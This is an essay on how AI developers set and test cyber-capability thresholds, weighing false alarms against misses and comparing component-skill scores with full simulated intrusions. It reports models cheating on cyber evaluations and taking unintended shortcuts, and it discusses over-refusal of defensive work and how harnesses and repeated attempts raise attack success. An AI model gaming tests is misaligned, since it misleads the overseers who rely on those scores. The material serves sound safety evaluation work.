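This is a good reason to discount scores from tests without defenders, where a model can fail a thousand times without consequence. It is less reassuring about real attacks, since many organisations are poorly defended. The models have also become stealthier. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 completed a range scenario that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed in February. The scenario temporarily locks out an attacker who sets off too many defences at once.

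### An alarm that stays on

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity after GPT-5.3-Codex passed all of the company's "canary thresholds", on the capture-the-flag tasks, CVE-Bench and the cyber range. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks but took a precautionary approach. The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks.

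The High rating then spread quickly. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) rated an Instant model High for the first time. In July, OpenAI rated all three versions of GPT-5.6 High, so the rating no longer distinguished its strongest new model from Luna, the weakest. By then OpenAI listed only two tests for High, the capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, and both measure component skills.

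But a trigger that fires for every model may be correct each time. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 gave significant uplift to novices and moderately skilled attackers, and thought it might remove some of the bottlenecks that the High definition refers to. If every model since then has been dangerous in this sense, they all need the safeguards, and it matters little that the rating doesn't rank them. The objection is strongest when a trigger fires for models that are not dangerous. GPT-5.3-Codex may have been such a model, but OpenAI's evidence did not settle whether it was.

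### A worked example

A false alarm occurs when a trigger fires for a model that does not pose the danger the trigger is meant to flag. How many false alarms a developer should accept depends on how much harm they do compared with missing a dangerous model. As an invented example, suppose developers release 20 models, two of which are dangerous. Let F be the harm from one false alarm and M the harm from one miss.

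| | Component trigger | Autonomy trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Harmless models flagged | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 2/18, or 11% | 1/1, or 100% |
| Cost of errors | 16F | M |

Before any test, a randomly chosen model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. After the component trigger fires, the chance is 11%, so the result adds almost no information. The trigger is more useful when it does not fire, because both of the models it did not flag are harmless. A low score on component skills can therefore help to show that a model is harmless.

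The component trigger is better only if one miss costs more than 16 false alarms (M > 16F). Severe harm means hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but most misses might lead to no disaster at all. If a miss had a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, its expected cost would be $2 billion, and the component trigger would be better only if a false alarm cost less than $125 million. A few weeks' delay to a leading model could plausibly cost more than that.

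### Defenders need the same skills

The harm from a false alarm also depends on who loses access to the model. People who maintain a program must find a flaw before they can fix it, and they may need to write an exploit to check that the fix works. OpenAI argued in December 2025 that attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. A high score for finding flaws is therefore evidence that a model is useful to defenders as well as dangerous.

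Some evidence suggests that this value is large. Epoch AI looked at 21 notable organisations around the time Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. The number of serious flaws they recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. One partner, the security company Palo Alto Networks, said the latest models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

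Epoch AI warns that much of the increase may come from higher spending, since Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited code library, it found one minor flaw and reported four false positives. If older models are nearly as good at finding flaws, defenders lose less when a developer restricts the newest one.

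In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI objects to limiting such models to a very small number of approved partners. It argues that attackers will not wait and that advanced skills spread quickly, so the best protection is to equip trusted defenders first. OpenAI has a commercial interest in wide access, but the argument has some force. According to Epoch AI, the startup AISLE claims that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw that someone else has found is easier than finding it, but a trigger set on recognition would already fire for models that nobody can withdraw.

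Strictly speaking, this argument is about what a developer should do after a trigger fires. OpenAI proposes giving stronger models to people it has vetted, under closer monitoring. A trigger that led only to such checks would hinder defenders much less than one that led to a general ban.

### What a false alarm costs

The most direct harm is that models refuse defensive work. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks GPT-5.5 for a working exploit of a published flaw to check that a fix worked. The standard version of the model flags or refuses the request, but a user in the company's Trusted Access for Cyber programme can get the help. A small organisation that has not applied for access might leave the fix unchecked. Anthropic similarly plans for its generally available models to block many or most requests in a category that includes writing exploits, although it expects some of them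 to be harmless.

OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some that do not appear directly related to cybersecurity. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic gave a similar warning about Claude Fable 5, a public model with extra precautions.

False alarms can also delay a model's development and release. Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* reports that OpenAI held back full access to GPT-5.3-Codex for outside software at launch. Such access would have let customers automate the model at scale. OpenAI later delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. Although OpenAI believes Astra had reached the Critical level, a false alarm at that level could cause a similar delay.

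The last cost is that staff may learn to ignore alarms. In the invented example, if the 18 flagged models arrive in random order, reviewers will on average see about five harmless ones before the first dangerous one. Suppose they come to dismiss each correct alarm with probability p, but always act on the rarer autonomy alarm. The component trigger then misses 2p dangerous models on average, and it is better only if:

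M > 16F / (1 − 2p)

If reviewers dismiss a quarter of correct alarms, the component trigger is better only when one miss is worse than 32 false alarms. If they dismiss half, it is never better, however bad a miss is.

It is unclear whether this is happening at AI companies. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made large gains in November 2025, OpenAI's internal safety advisers recommended against a High rating and asked for harder tests, but they also recommended faster investment in safeguards. OpenAI applied its High safeguards in February, when all three tests crossed their thresholds. A critic might see the advice against a High rating as explaining away a warning, but the advice to invest in safeguards and the February decision are evidence against that.

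### Making alarms cheap

The best answer to these objections is that a component trigger need not lead directly to burdensome safeguards. A developer could respond with closer testing, and restrict the model only if that testing also raised concerns. Google DeepMind similarly uses alert thresholds to give a warning separate from the main threshold.

In the invented example, suppose closer testing of a model costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, so testing all 18 flagged models costs 1.8F. If the tests confirm both dangerous models and clear 14 of the 16 harmless ones, two false alarms remain, and the total cost is 3.8F. The component trigger is then better if one miss costs more than 3.8F, compared with 16F without the testing.

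OpenAI already does something like this to decide whether a High model might be Critical. It gave GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol real, widely used software, a large amount of computing power and a system for checking whether any exploit worked. Neither model produced a working exploit of critical severity in the standard set-up. Component scores were still useful for deciding which models needed this expensive test. OpenAI did not run it on the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 because they had scored lower than Sol on tests such as capture-the-flag tasks.

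But alarms that take little work to check help only if the closer test catches the dangerous model that the autonomy trigger would miss. If the test clears that model, the developer has done extra testing and still missed the danger. This is likely if the test requires the model to do everything alone. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.5 found promising flaws in hardened software, and its main weakness was judging which of them to pursue and how to turn them into exploits. OpenAI counted this weakness as evidence against a Critical rating, although a skilled attacker working with the model might have supplied that judgement.

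## Warning levels below the main threshold, and decisions without a fixed threshold

A developer can keep a high threshold for its strictest safeguards and also set a lower one that triggers earlier and only requires the developer to look more closely. Google DeepMind does this with its alert thresholds. OpenAI has done something similar by applying its High safeguards to a model before it had proof that the model had reached the High level. A developer can also judge each model individually, without a fixed threshold for hacking, as Anthropic did when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

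### How an alert threshold works

Google DeepMind tests its models at intervals, so a model could reach a CCL between two tests without anyone noticing. The company's alert threshold is meant to prevent this by sitting below the CCL, which leaves a safety buffer between the two levels. According to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro* model card (2026), the document Google DeepMind published to describe that model, if a model has not reached the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the CCL.

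The buffer therefore must be at least as large as the progress models can make between tests. Suppose hacking ability could be scored from 0 to 100, the CCL were at 80, and models gained at most 15 points between tests. The alert would have to be at 65 or lower. If progress sped up to 25 points, Google DeepMind would have to lower the alert to 55 or test more often, and its framework allows for both. The buffer may also need to leave some months to build safeguards.

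In its framework, Google DeepMind describes a process that goes roughly like this:

1. Before it first releases a new frontier model to outside users, the company runs "early warning evaluations", which are tests built around particular attack scenarios. It gives the model tools and extra computing power, to allow for what users might add.
2. It compares the results with the alert threshold, which can also take account of expert opinion and other information.
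3. If the model has reached the alert, experts estimate how close it is to the CCL and how much risk it poses. Google DeepMind involves outside experts "as needed".
4. The company draws up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and protecting it from theft.
5. If the risk still seems acceptable and the model seems far from the CCL, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

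Google DeepMind repeats the full assessment for a later version of a model only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk.

Under the framework, a model is acceptable for further development and release if it has reached no CCL and none of the lower formal levels that exist for some risks. A model can therefore set off the cyber alert and still be released with whatever safeguards the response plan contains. The framework requires an accepted safety case only at the CCL.

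### Moving the alarm

Letting a developer move an alert makes sense when the alert is set too low. If the alert in the example above were at 50, it would fire for models that could not reach the CCL for a long time, and the company would spend effort on needless follow-up tests. Raising it to 65 would avoid this and keep a sufficient buffer, but 70 would be too high because a model at 69 could pass the CCL before the next test.

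This calculation only works if the company knows roughly where the CCL is on its scale and how fast models are improving, but it usually knows neither very well. The company also relies on its own tests to judge whether a model is "distant" from the CCL, so a weak test could both miss a danger and justify a later warning. It makes this judgement just when an alert has given it extra work.

The framework gives outsiders little means of checking the decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement and asks when outside experts would take part, who could block a release, and what would happen if internal teams disagreed. These questions apply to alert thresholds too. Google DeepMind could answer part of the criticism by publishing the old and new thresholds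 whenever it moves an alert, along with the test results that justified the change.

An alert can also disappear when a company revises its framework, as happened with Google DeepMind's alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached that alert. At first Google could not rule out that the model had also reached the CCL, but later analysis ruled this out. Google then revised its framework in September 2025, and in November it found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert.

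Google attributes the difference to a framework better calibrated to real harm, and it kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. The new calibration may well be an improvement, since Google's earlier concern about Deep Think turned out to be a false alarm. However, Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on one set of biology questions and showed no significant change on another. Someone who followed only the alerts would have seen the warning disappear and missed that improvement in skill.

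### What happened with Gemini

The cyber alert has remained active for much longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold in 2025, and Google confirmed that neither had reached the CCL. The Gemini 3 Pro results, published that November, show most clearly how Google distinguishes the two levels.

To decide what to test, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading worms. For each case, one or two specialists estimated what each phase cost the attackers. Google also estimated how much of each phase AI could automate. It then built tests around four skills these attacks require: gathering information, making tools, using tools, and staying hidden.

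The first set of tests contains 50 challenges, of which 12 are hard. Each covers a single bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The second set contains 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks. A model might have to gather information, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and then exploit another flaw. Google gives a model between ten and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds.

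Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard single-skill challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It found unintended shortcuts in two of them, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved both in the intended way. This result on the single-skill challenges put the model above the alert threshold. It solved none of the 13 whole attacks, and Google took these preliminary results as confirmation that it was still below the CCL.

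Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the maximum on the first test and zero on the second, so neither could show how far it was from the CCL. A model that failed only at the last stage of every attack would score zero on the second test, the same as a model that got stuck at the first stage. But it would be much closer to completing an attack, and much more useful to a criminal who could do the last stage.

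Google's CCL concerns how much a model helps attackers and does not require autonomy. But Google used a test of autonomy to confirm that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL, which again raises the complaint that such tests detect risk too late. Suppose an attack has seven equally expensive phases and a model can do five of them. The model would fail a test that requires completing the whole attack, but it would cut the attackers' costs by about 70%.

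Google recognizes that AI could make sophisticated attacks cheaper by partly automating key skills, and cybersecurity experts review the test results before deciding whether a model has reached the CCL. The outside testers also gave some support to Google's conclusion, finding that the model was faster than people at certain well-defined tasks but still had more difficulty with hard ones. But an estimate of how much Gemini 3 Pro reduced the total cost of an attack would be better evidence about uplift than a score of zero.

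### What an alert adds once it has fired

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro further in February 2026 because its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had reached the alert. It found the new model more capable at hacking, but still short of the uplift that the CCL requires. It also tested Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing power to work on a problem. Even with a lot of computing power, Deep Think did not appear more capable than the ordinary mode, and it did considerably worse when running costs were included.

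Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), published in May, and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), published in July, describe the same procedure for two smaller models. The company judged that neither model was meaningfully more capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the areas the framework covers, so it relied on the earlier results for most risks. It still tested both models for hacking, because the series had already reached the cyber alert, and found both below the CCL. In July it also strengthened the safeguards against cyber misuse.

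In these cases the alert led to tests that the company might otherwise have skipped. However, the model cards give only conclusions for cyber, without scores. They show that Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 3 Pro, but not by how much, or whether it completed any of the 13 whole attacks that Gemini 3 Pro had failed.

The cyber alert is much like a component trigger in that high scores on single skills set it off and it has stayed on from one model to the next. The main difference is that the alert leads first to closer testing, so a false alarm is less serious. The Frontier Model Forum allows for this difference when it describes thresholds as points at which a model may need further assessment, stronger safeguards or both.

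But once a model has crossed the alert threshold, the alert no longer provides its intended assurance that the CCL is at least one testing interval away. Since the Gemini 2.5 models crossed it, Google DeepMind has had to measure the remaining distance directly, so its estimate depends on how good the follow-up tests are.

One remedy would be a second alert closer to the CCL. Google DeepMind could count how many stages of each simulated attack a model completes, or how many hints from a person it needs to finish. For example, the alert might trigger when a model completes any of the 13 attacks with a single hint. This measure could rise gradually from one model to the next, and it would also give some indication of how useful the model is to a person working with it. However, experts would have to decide what counts as a hint, and a skilled attacker might give better hints than the testers.

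### Gemini 4 and access for defenders first

In autumn 2026 Google gave its newest models to defenders first. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October that the company was initially offering Argon to a select group through its Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals around the world. Four weeks later, Google released a stronger model, Carbon, in the same way, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026).

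Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates the model's abilities and its safeguards separately. It assesses the model against the cyber CCL, with outside testing. It also covers how much harmful hacking the safeguards catch and how well they resist attempts to bypass them.

Restricting a model to defenders does not show that it has reached the CCL. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to release a model to a small number of trusted testers without a full assessment, provided the responsible internal body would accept the remaining risk even if the model had reached the CCL. Google can therefore let a small group of defenders start work before anyone has established how dangerous the model is.

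Restricted release is an attractive response to an uncertain alert because it avoids some of the harm that a false alarm would do to defenders. It is less useful for judging whether the thresholds work, since a company might choose it because a model had reached the CCL, because it was unsure whether the model had, or because it wanted to give defenders a head start anyway.

### Lower levels for other risks

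When Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026, it added Tracked Capability Levels below the CCLs. A model reaches one when it could cause significant but not severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that these levels would help the company spot and evaluate "less extreme risks sooner".

Unlike an alert threshold, which warns of a danger that may be approaching, a Tracked Capability Level concerns a danger that already exists. If a model reaches a Tracked Capability Level for misuse, Google DeepMind must develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and get internal approval before it releases the model to outside users. The process is lighter than at a CCL because it does not require a safety case.

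Google DeepMind set one Tracked Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It set another for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and use facts about its own circumstances. It set none for cyber, though it may add more levels as its threat analysis develops. So the framework has no formal category for a model that makes costly but not severe cyberattacks much easier. Such a model might well set off the alert, but Google DeepMind would decide how to respond case by case.

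The GovAI commentary welcomed the new levels because they address risks before those risks become severe. The case for such a level seems at least as strong for cyber as for weapons, because cyberattacks vary in size and many could do significant harm before one does severe harm.

However, a cyber level modelled on the weapons one might not be very informative. The weapons level applies when a model's help creates a material risk of attacks that could do significant harm. Ordinary ransomware gangs can already do significant harm, so almost any model that is good at writing exploits might reach an equivalent cyber level. To avoid this, Google DeepMind would have to say how much additional harm counts as significant. According to the commentary, Google DeepMind had not explained the difference between significant and severe harm even for weapons.

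### Treating a model as High without proof

OpenAI's main threshold is High, and the company has dealt with uncertainty by requiring less proof that a model has reached it. It did this with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, two months after it began planning as though every new model could reach High.

Planning for High in advance let OpenAI start work on safeguards before any alert and have them ready when a test result came in. Classifying the model as High then committed OpenAI to using them. Google DeepMind's alert commits the company to less, because it leaves the company to choose its response.

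GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro both scored high on single skills and zero on a demanding test of multi-stage attacks, but only OpenAI treated its model as having reached the company's cyber threshold. The two decisions may be consistent, because a model can reach OpenAI's High threshold through component skills alone, while Google DeepMind's CCL requires added harm on a severe scale. GPT-5.3-Codex had also done well on OpenAI's own cyber range. Even so, a company's choice of threshold and standard of proof can matter as much as the model's test results.

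Similarly, if Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model accordingly and applies matching safeguards. Both companies thus put the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. No test can exclude every possibility, so how demanding this is depends on how much evidence the companies require to rule something out.

The harm from a miss (M) and from a false alarm (F) also determines how much doubt should be enough. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. If safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth applying when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or in other words when:

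p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a miss has an expected cost of $2 billion and a false alarm costs $100 million. Safeguards are then worth applying if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 5%. If a false alarm cost $1 billion, the chance would have to be above 33%. By this calculation, a developer that must "rule out" danger is reasonable if it takes that to mean a chance below a few per cent and false alarms are fairly cheap. It is too cautious if it applies costly safeguards whenever it can imagine some way for the model to be dangerous.

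A precautionary classification is also hard to reverse. If OpenAI cannot rule out that one model is High, it will probably find it even harder to rule this out for a more capable successor. Unless it has a better test, or evidence from actual use that attackers gained little, it will keep applying the same safeguards to every later model, including some that may not need them. In August 2026, OpenAI applied the same standard of proof to its Critical level, where a mistake in either direction would have worse consequences.

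### Acting without a fixed threshold

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but none for cyber. It listed cyber operations among the capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but for which Anthropic did not yet know the right threshold. The Frontier Model Forum later collected the wording of this entry as Anthropic's cyber threshold, but the entry described something for Anthropic to investigate and did not commit the company to particular safeguards.

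For cyber, the policy did commit Anthropic to consulting experts, testing its models before or after release, and recording any notable results. Anthropic also said it would consider giving different users different levels of access, or releasing a model in stages.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and gave access to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before others had models with similar skills. Anthropic said in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction.

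The episode is the best evidence for flexibility. Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking skills, although no cyber threshold required it to. A threshold set on the older, saturated tests might not have helped much, because Mythos Preview scored almost the same on them as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public with safeguards. By considering all the evidence, Anthropic could respond to an ability that a fixed cutoff score might not have caught.

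Flexibility also gave Anthropic more choice in how to respond. A threshold often comes with safeguards that the developer chose before it knew what the dangerous model would be like. Anthropic instead let some defenders use Mythos Preview. A policy that required strong safeguards before release might have delayed their access.

The objection is that nothing obliges Anthropic to do the same next time. It had no cyber threshold, so releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would not have broken one. If the company is short of money when a future model is ready, or a competitor has just released something similar, its managers might reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. Outsiders would find it difficult to say that the company had broken a promise.

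One cautious decision is also weak evidence about flexibility. People noticed the restriction of Mythos Preview because Anthropic announced it. If a developer without a threshold decides that a model needs no special treatment, it may not announce that decision, and outsiders can't tell whether it considered the question carefully. Judging the approach fairly would require seeing the evidence for all such decisions, including those that ended in an ordinary release.

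Commercial motives make the evidence even harder to interpret, because a restricted release can reduce harm but can also save computing power or give a company's largest customers an advantage. This doesn't show that Anthropic acted for those reasons. But if it had published a threshold beforehand, outsiders could at least have compared the decision with it.

Defenders of flexibility can reply that thresholds bind developers less than they seem to. OpenAI may loosen its requirements in response to a competitor's release, and Google DeepMind may move its alerts. Both companies also judge for themselves whether a model has reached a level. Google at first restricted its Gemini 4 models to defenders, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, even though only Google had a formal cyber threshold.

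This reply is partly persuasive, but it does not make the two approaches equal. A developer with a threshold has to explain itself if it leaves out the promised safeguards after finding that a model has reached the threshold. If it changes the threshold, people can compare the new wording with the old. These constraints are fairly weak, but they make it more embarrassing for a developer to change its mind under pressure.

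A developer could get some of the same benefit by binding itself to a procedure, such as publishing the reasons for its decision before each major release. It would include what it found about the model's hacking ability, what access it considered, and what evidence would have changed its decision. Outside reviewers who can see the unpublished results could then judge whether the reasons were good.

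Anthropic has gone some way towards this. According to the GovAI commentary, it has committed to publishing Risk Reports on its models and to seeking outside review of them under certain conditions. The commentary recommends that Google DeepMind do something similar. Such reviews would be useful even with a threshold, but a developer that has no threshold for hacking depends on them more. They would constrain the developer most if reviewers saw the evidence before the release, while the developer could still change its decision.

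## How well component scores predict complete intrusions

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex each did well on tests of single skills but failed every scenario in a harder test of multi-stage attacks. Much of this gap arises because the chance of failure accumulates with each step, so a model that rarely fails at any one step may still fail somewhere in a long attack.

### A chain of 32 steps

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the length of a simulated attack that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test models. If a model has the same chance r of succeeding at each step, the steps are independent, and a single failure ends the attack, then the model completes the attack with probability r³².

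| Success rate per step | Chance of completing the attack | Average steps completed | Chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 | 83% |
| 95% | 19% | 15 | Over 99% |
| 99% | 72% | 27 | Over 99% |

Component scores therefore overstate the danger at first. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps would fail to complete the attack about 97 times in 100, even though it may look almost ready to attack by itself. A trigger set at 85% on a test of single skills would fire for a model with less than a 1% chance of completing the attack.

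Once the component score is high, a small gain sharply raises the chance of a complete attack. As the score rises from 90% to 99%, that chance rises from 3% to 72%. Suppose a model's error rate starts at 10% and halves every four months as new versions are released. After a year, the component score is almost 99%, and the chance of a complete attack has risen from 3% to 67%.

Neither kind of test gives much warning of this jump. On a component test with 40 tasks, a model with a 95% success rate would fail two on average and a model with a 99% success rate would fail fewer than one, and chance could easily hide that difference. A test that counts only complete attacks would probably record no successes at the start, since a model that succeeds at 90% of steps has a 70% chance of failing all ten attempts. The average number of steps completed rises more evenly, so a trigger based on that number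 could fire earlier than one based on complete attacks.

Real attacks don't fit these assumptions. A model that fails at a step can often try another method, so its chance of getting past the step may be much higher than its score on a short test. Steps also differ in difficulty. If a model succeeds 99% of the time at 31 steps and 10% of the time at the remaining one, its average success rate per step is 96%, but it completes only 7% of attacks. If a person did the difficult step, the completion rate would rise to 73%.

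### Repeated attempts

An attacker may need only one success. If an attack has a 5% chance of working and the attacker tries it 50 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, provided the attempts are independent. A model that nearly always fails a test of whole attacks could therefore still be dangerous when used by someone who can keep trying.

Money is not much of an obstacle to repeated attempts. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), one full-length attempt at its corporate network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download. Fifty attempts would cost about $4,250, $2,300 and $60 respectively. The cheapest model also made less progress, so its attempts were less useful.

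Detection is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each failed attempt has a one-in-five chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls from 92% to 21%. If half the failures alert the defenders, it falls below 10%.

But this protects only a single target. A ransomware gang may not care which company it robs, so it could try 50 companies once each. If one company caught it, it could still attack the next, unless the companies shared what they had learned or the AI developer noticed the pattern and closed the gang's account.

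Correlated failures also weaken the calculation. Suppose a model succeeds half of the time on one in ten networks and never on the others, because they require a skill it lacks. Its average success rate is still 5%. Fifty attempts on one randomly chosen network would have at most a 10% chance of at least one success, because on most networks every attempt would fail for the same reason. Fifty attempts on different networks would still have a 92% chance. The retry calculation is therefore a better guide to crime against many weak targets than to an attack on one important target.

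### Results on simulated networks

AISI has run complete attacks on two cyber ranges, so the results can be compared with predictions from component scores. AISI researcher Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute turned to ranges because capture-the-flag tasks were too limited for evaluating advanced models.

AISI's simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the first break-in. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model then has to explore the network, exploit a web application, steal passwords and move between machines. Later steps include reverse engineering, compromising the system that builds the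 company's software, and taking data out of the network. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

The other range, Cooling Tower, concerns operational technology, meaning the computers that control industrial equipment. It also has ordinary IT sections.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It got stuck in the IT sections of Cooling Tower and did not complete it, so that failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

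AISI then tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. In June, Epoch AI noted that every other model had failed all ten of its attempts at Cooling Tower.

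The best result on the corporate network rose from no completions to six in ten between February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and May. The last part of that rise came from an updated version of an existing model, so a developer that tests only new models could miss a similar jump.

The results fit a chain in which some steps are harder than others. If every step were equally hard, the average number of steps completed would determine how many full attacks to expect. The table compares that expectation with the actual results. The figures for Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

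| Model | Average steps completed | Full attacks expected in ten attempts if steps were equal | Full attacks observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | About 2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 4 or 5 | 3 |

All three models completed fewer attacks than expected, though ten attempts per model is a small sample. A likely reason is that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, which TechInformed points out. A model that has completed half of the steps can therefore still have well over half of the work left.

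Neither range had active defenders or defensive tools, and models weren't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Active defenders might greatly reduce the success rate. In the 32-step example, a model with 99% reliability at each step completes 72% of attacks, but if defenders also have a 5% chance of stopping it at each step, it completes 14%.

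In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may not always reflect the skill a test was designed to measure.

### What tests of single skills leave out

The length of the chain explains only part of the gap between component scores and performance on complete intrusions, because a whole attack also requires skills that short tasks barely test. Results from Irregular show how large that gap can be.

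Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports results on a private set of self-contained hacking tasks. The hard ones require a model to combine several flaws, work out undocumented network protocols, or break unfamiliar cryptography. Success on these rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. The figures are averages over the best models of the time, and Irregular attributes the rise partly to better tools around the models. Many of the hard tasks are short chains of steps, so the rise may be an example of the sudden jump in the calculation above.

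Even so, Irregular found that models of that period could not carry out a full intrusion alone. They often wrote correct commands and suggested sensible next steps, but they struggled to keep to a plan over thousands of actions, remember the network's layout, and change course after a dead end. These weaknesses also mean the steps are not independent, since a model that misremembers which machine holds the passwords may fail at every later step that needs them.

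It is hard to tell how much each kind of weakness matters. When GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 of The Last Ones, AISI could not tell from its progress alone whether the model lacked a hacking skill or the ability to plan that far ahead. The difference affects how long a warning might last, because a missing skill may persist until someone trains a better model, but a person might be able to supply a missing plan straight away.

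Better software around a model might also help it complete whole attacks. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on a corporate network, and only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion unaided. The firm then gave the model ranked 15th an attack harness, a program that helps a model run an attack, and that model matched the leader. An outsider with such a harness could therefore close much of the gap between a model's component skills and its performance on whole attacks.

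Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a set of multi-stage scenarios that test whole attacks. To build them, Irregular studies real incidents, maps the choices the attackers faced, and creates new networks with realistic security controls and monitoring. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on these scenarios was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for its successor, Astra. Gains on single tasks were smaller because Sol already did well. Scores rose from 94% to 100% for network attacks and from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting flaws.

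The chain calculation predicts roughly this pattern, with modest gains near the top of the component tests and a doubling on whole attacks. But a model with perfect scores on two groups of component tasks still failed two-fifths of the time on the scenarios, so it must have some other weakness. One possibility is difficulty avoiding detection, where Astra scored only 52%, almost the same as Sol. Irregular also saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target.

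Component scores can still help to rank models. *It was in the system card*, a blog post by onyxdigital, collects figures that Anthropic published in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 turned crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 8.8% of trials, Opus 5 in 52.4%, and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. On nine of Irregular's scenarios, which test whole attacks, their success rates were 24.4%, 33.7% and 47.0%. The models rank in the same order on both tests, but from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 the exploit score rose about tenfold while the success rate on whole attacks only about doubled.

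The Last Ones range did not distinguish between the two stronger models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Opus 5 completed it in eight of ten attempts, and AISI judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks. Beyond a certain level, more skill at browser exploits probably made little difference on this range, because its weaknesses included outdated software.

### Finding the stages that cost attackers most

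If some skills matter much more than others, a developer could give those skills more weight. Google DeepMind proposed a way to identify them in March 2025. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, looked for the stages of an attack where AI could remove the attacker's main cost. Their method has four stages:

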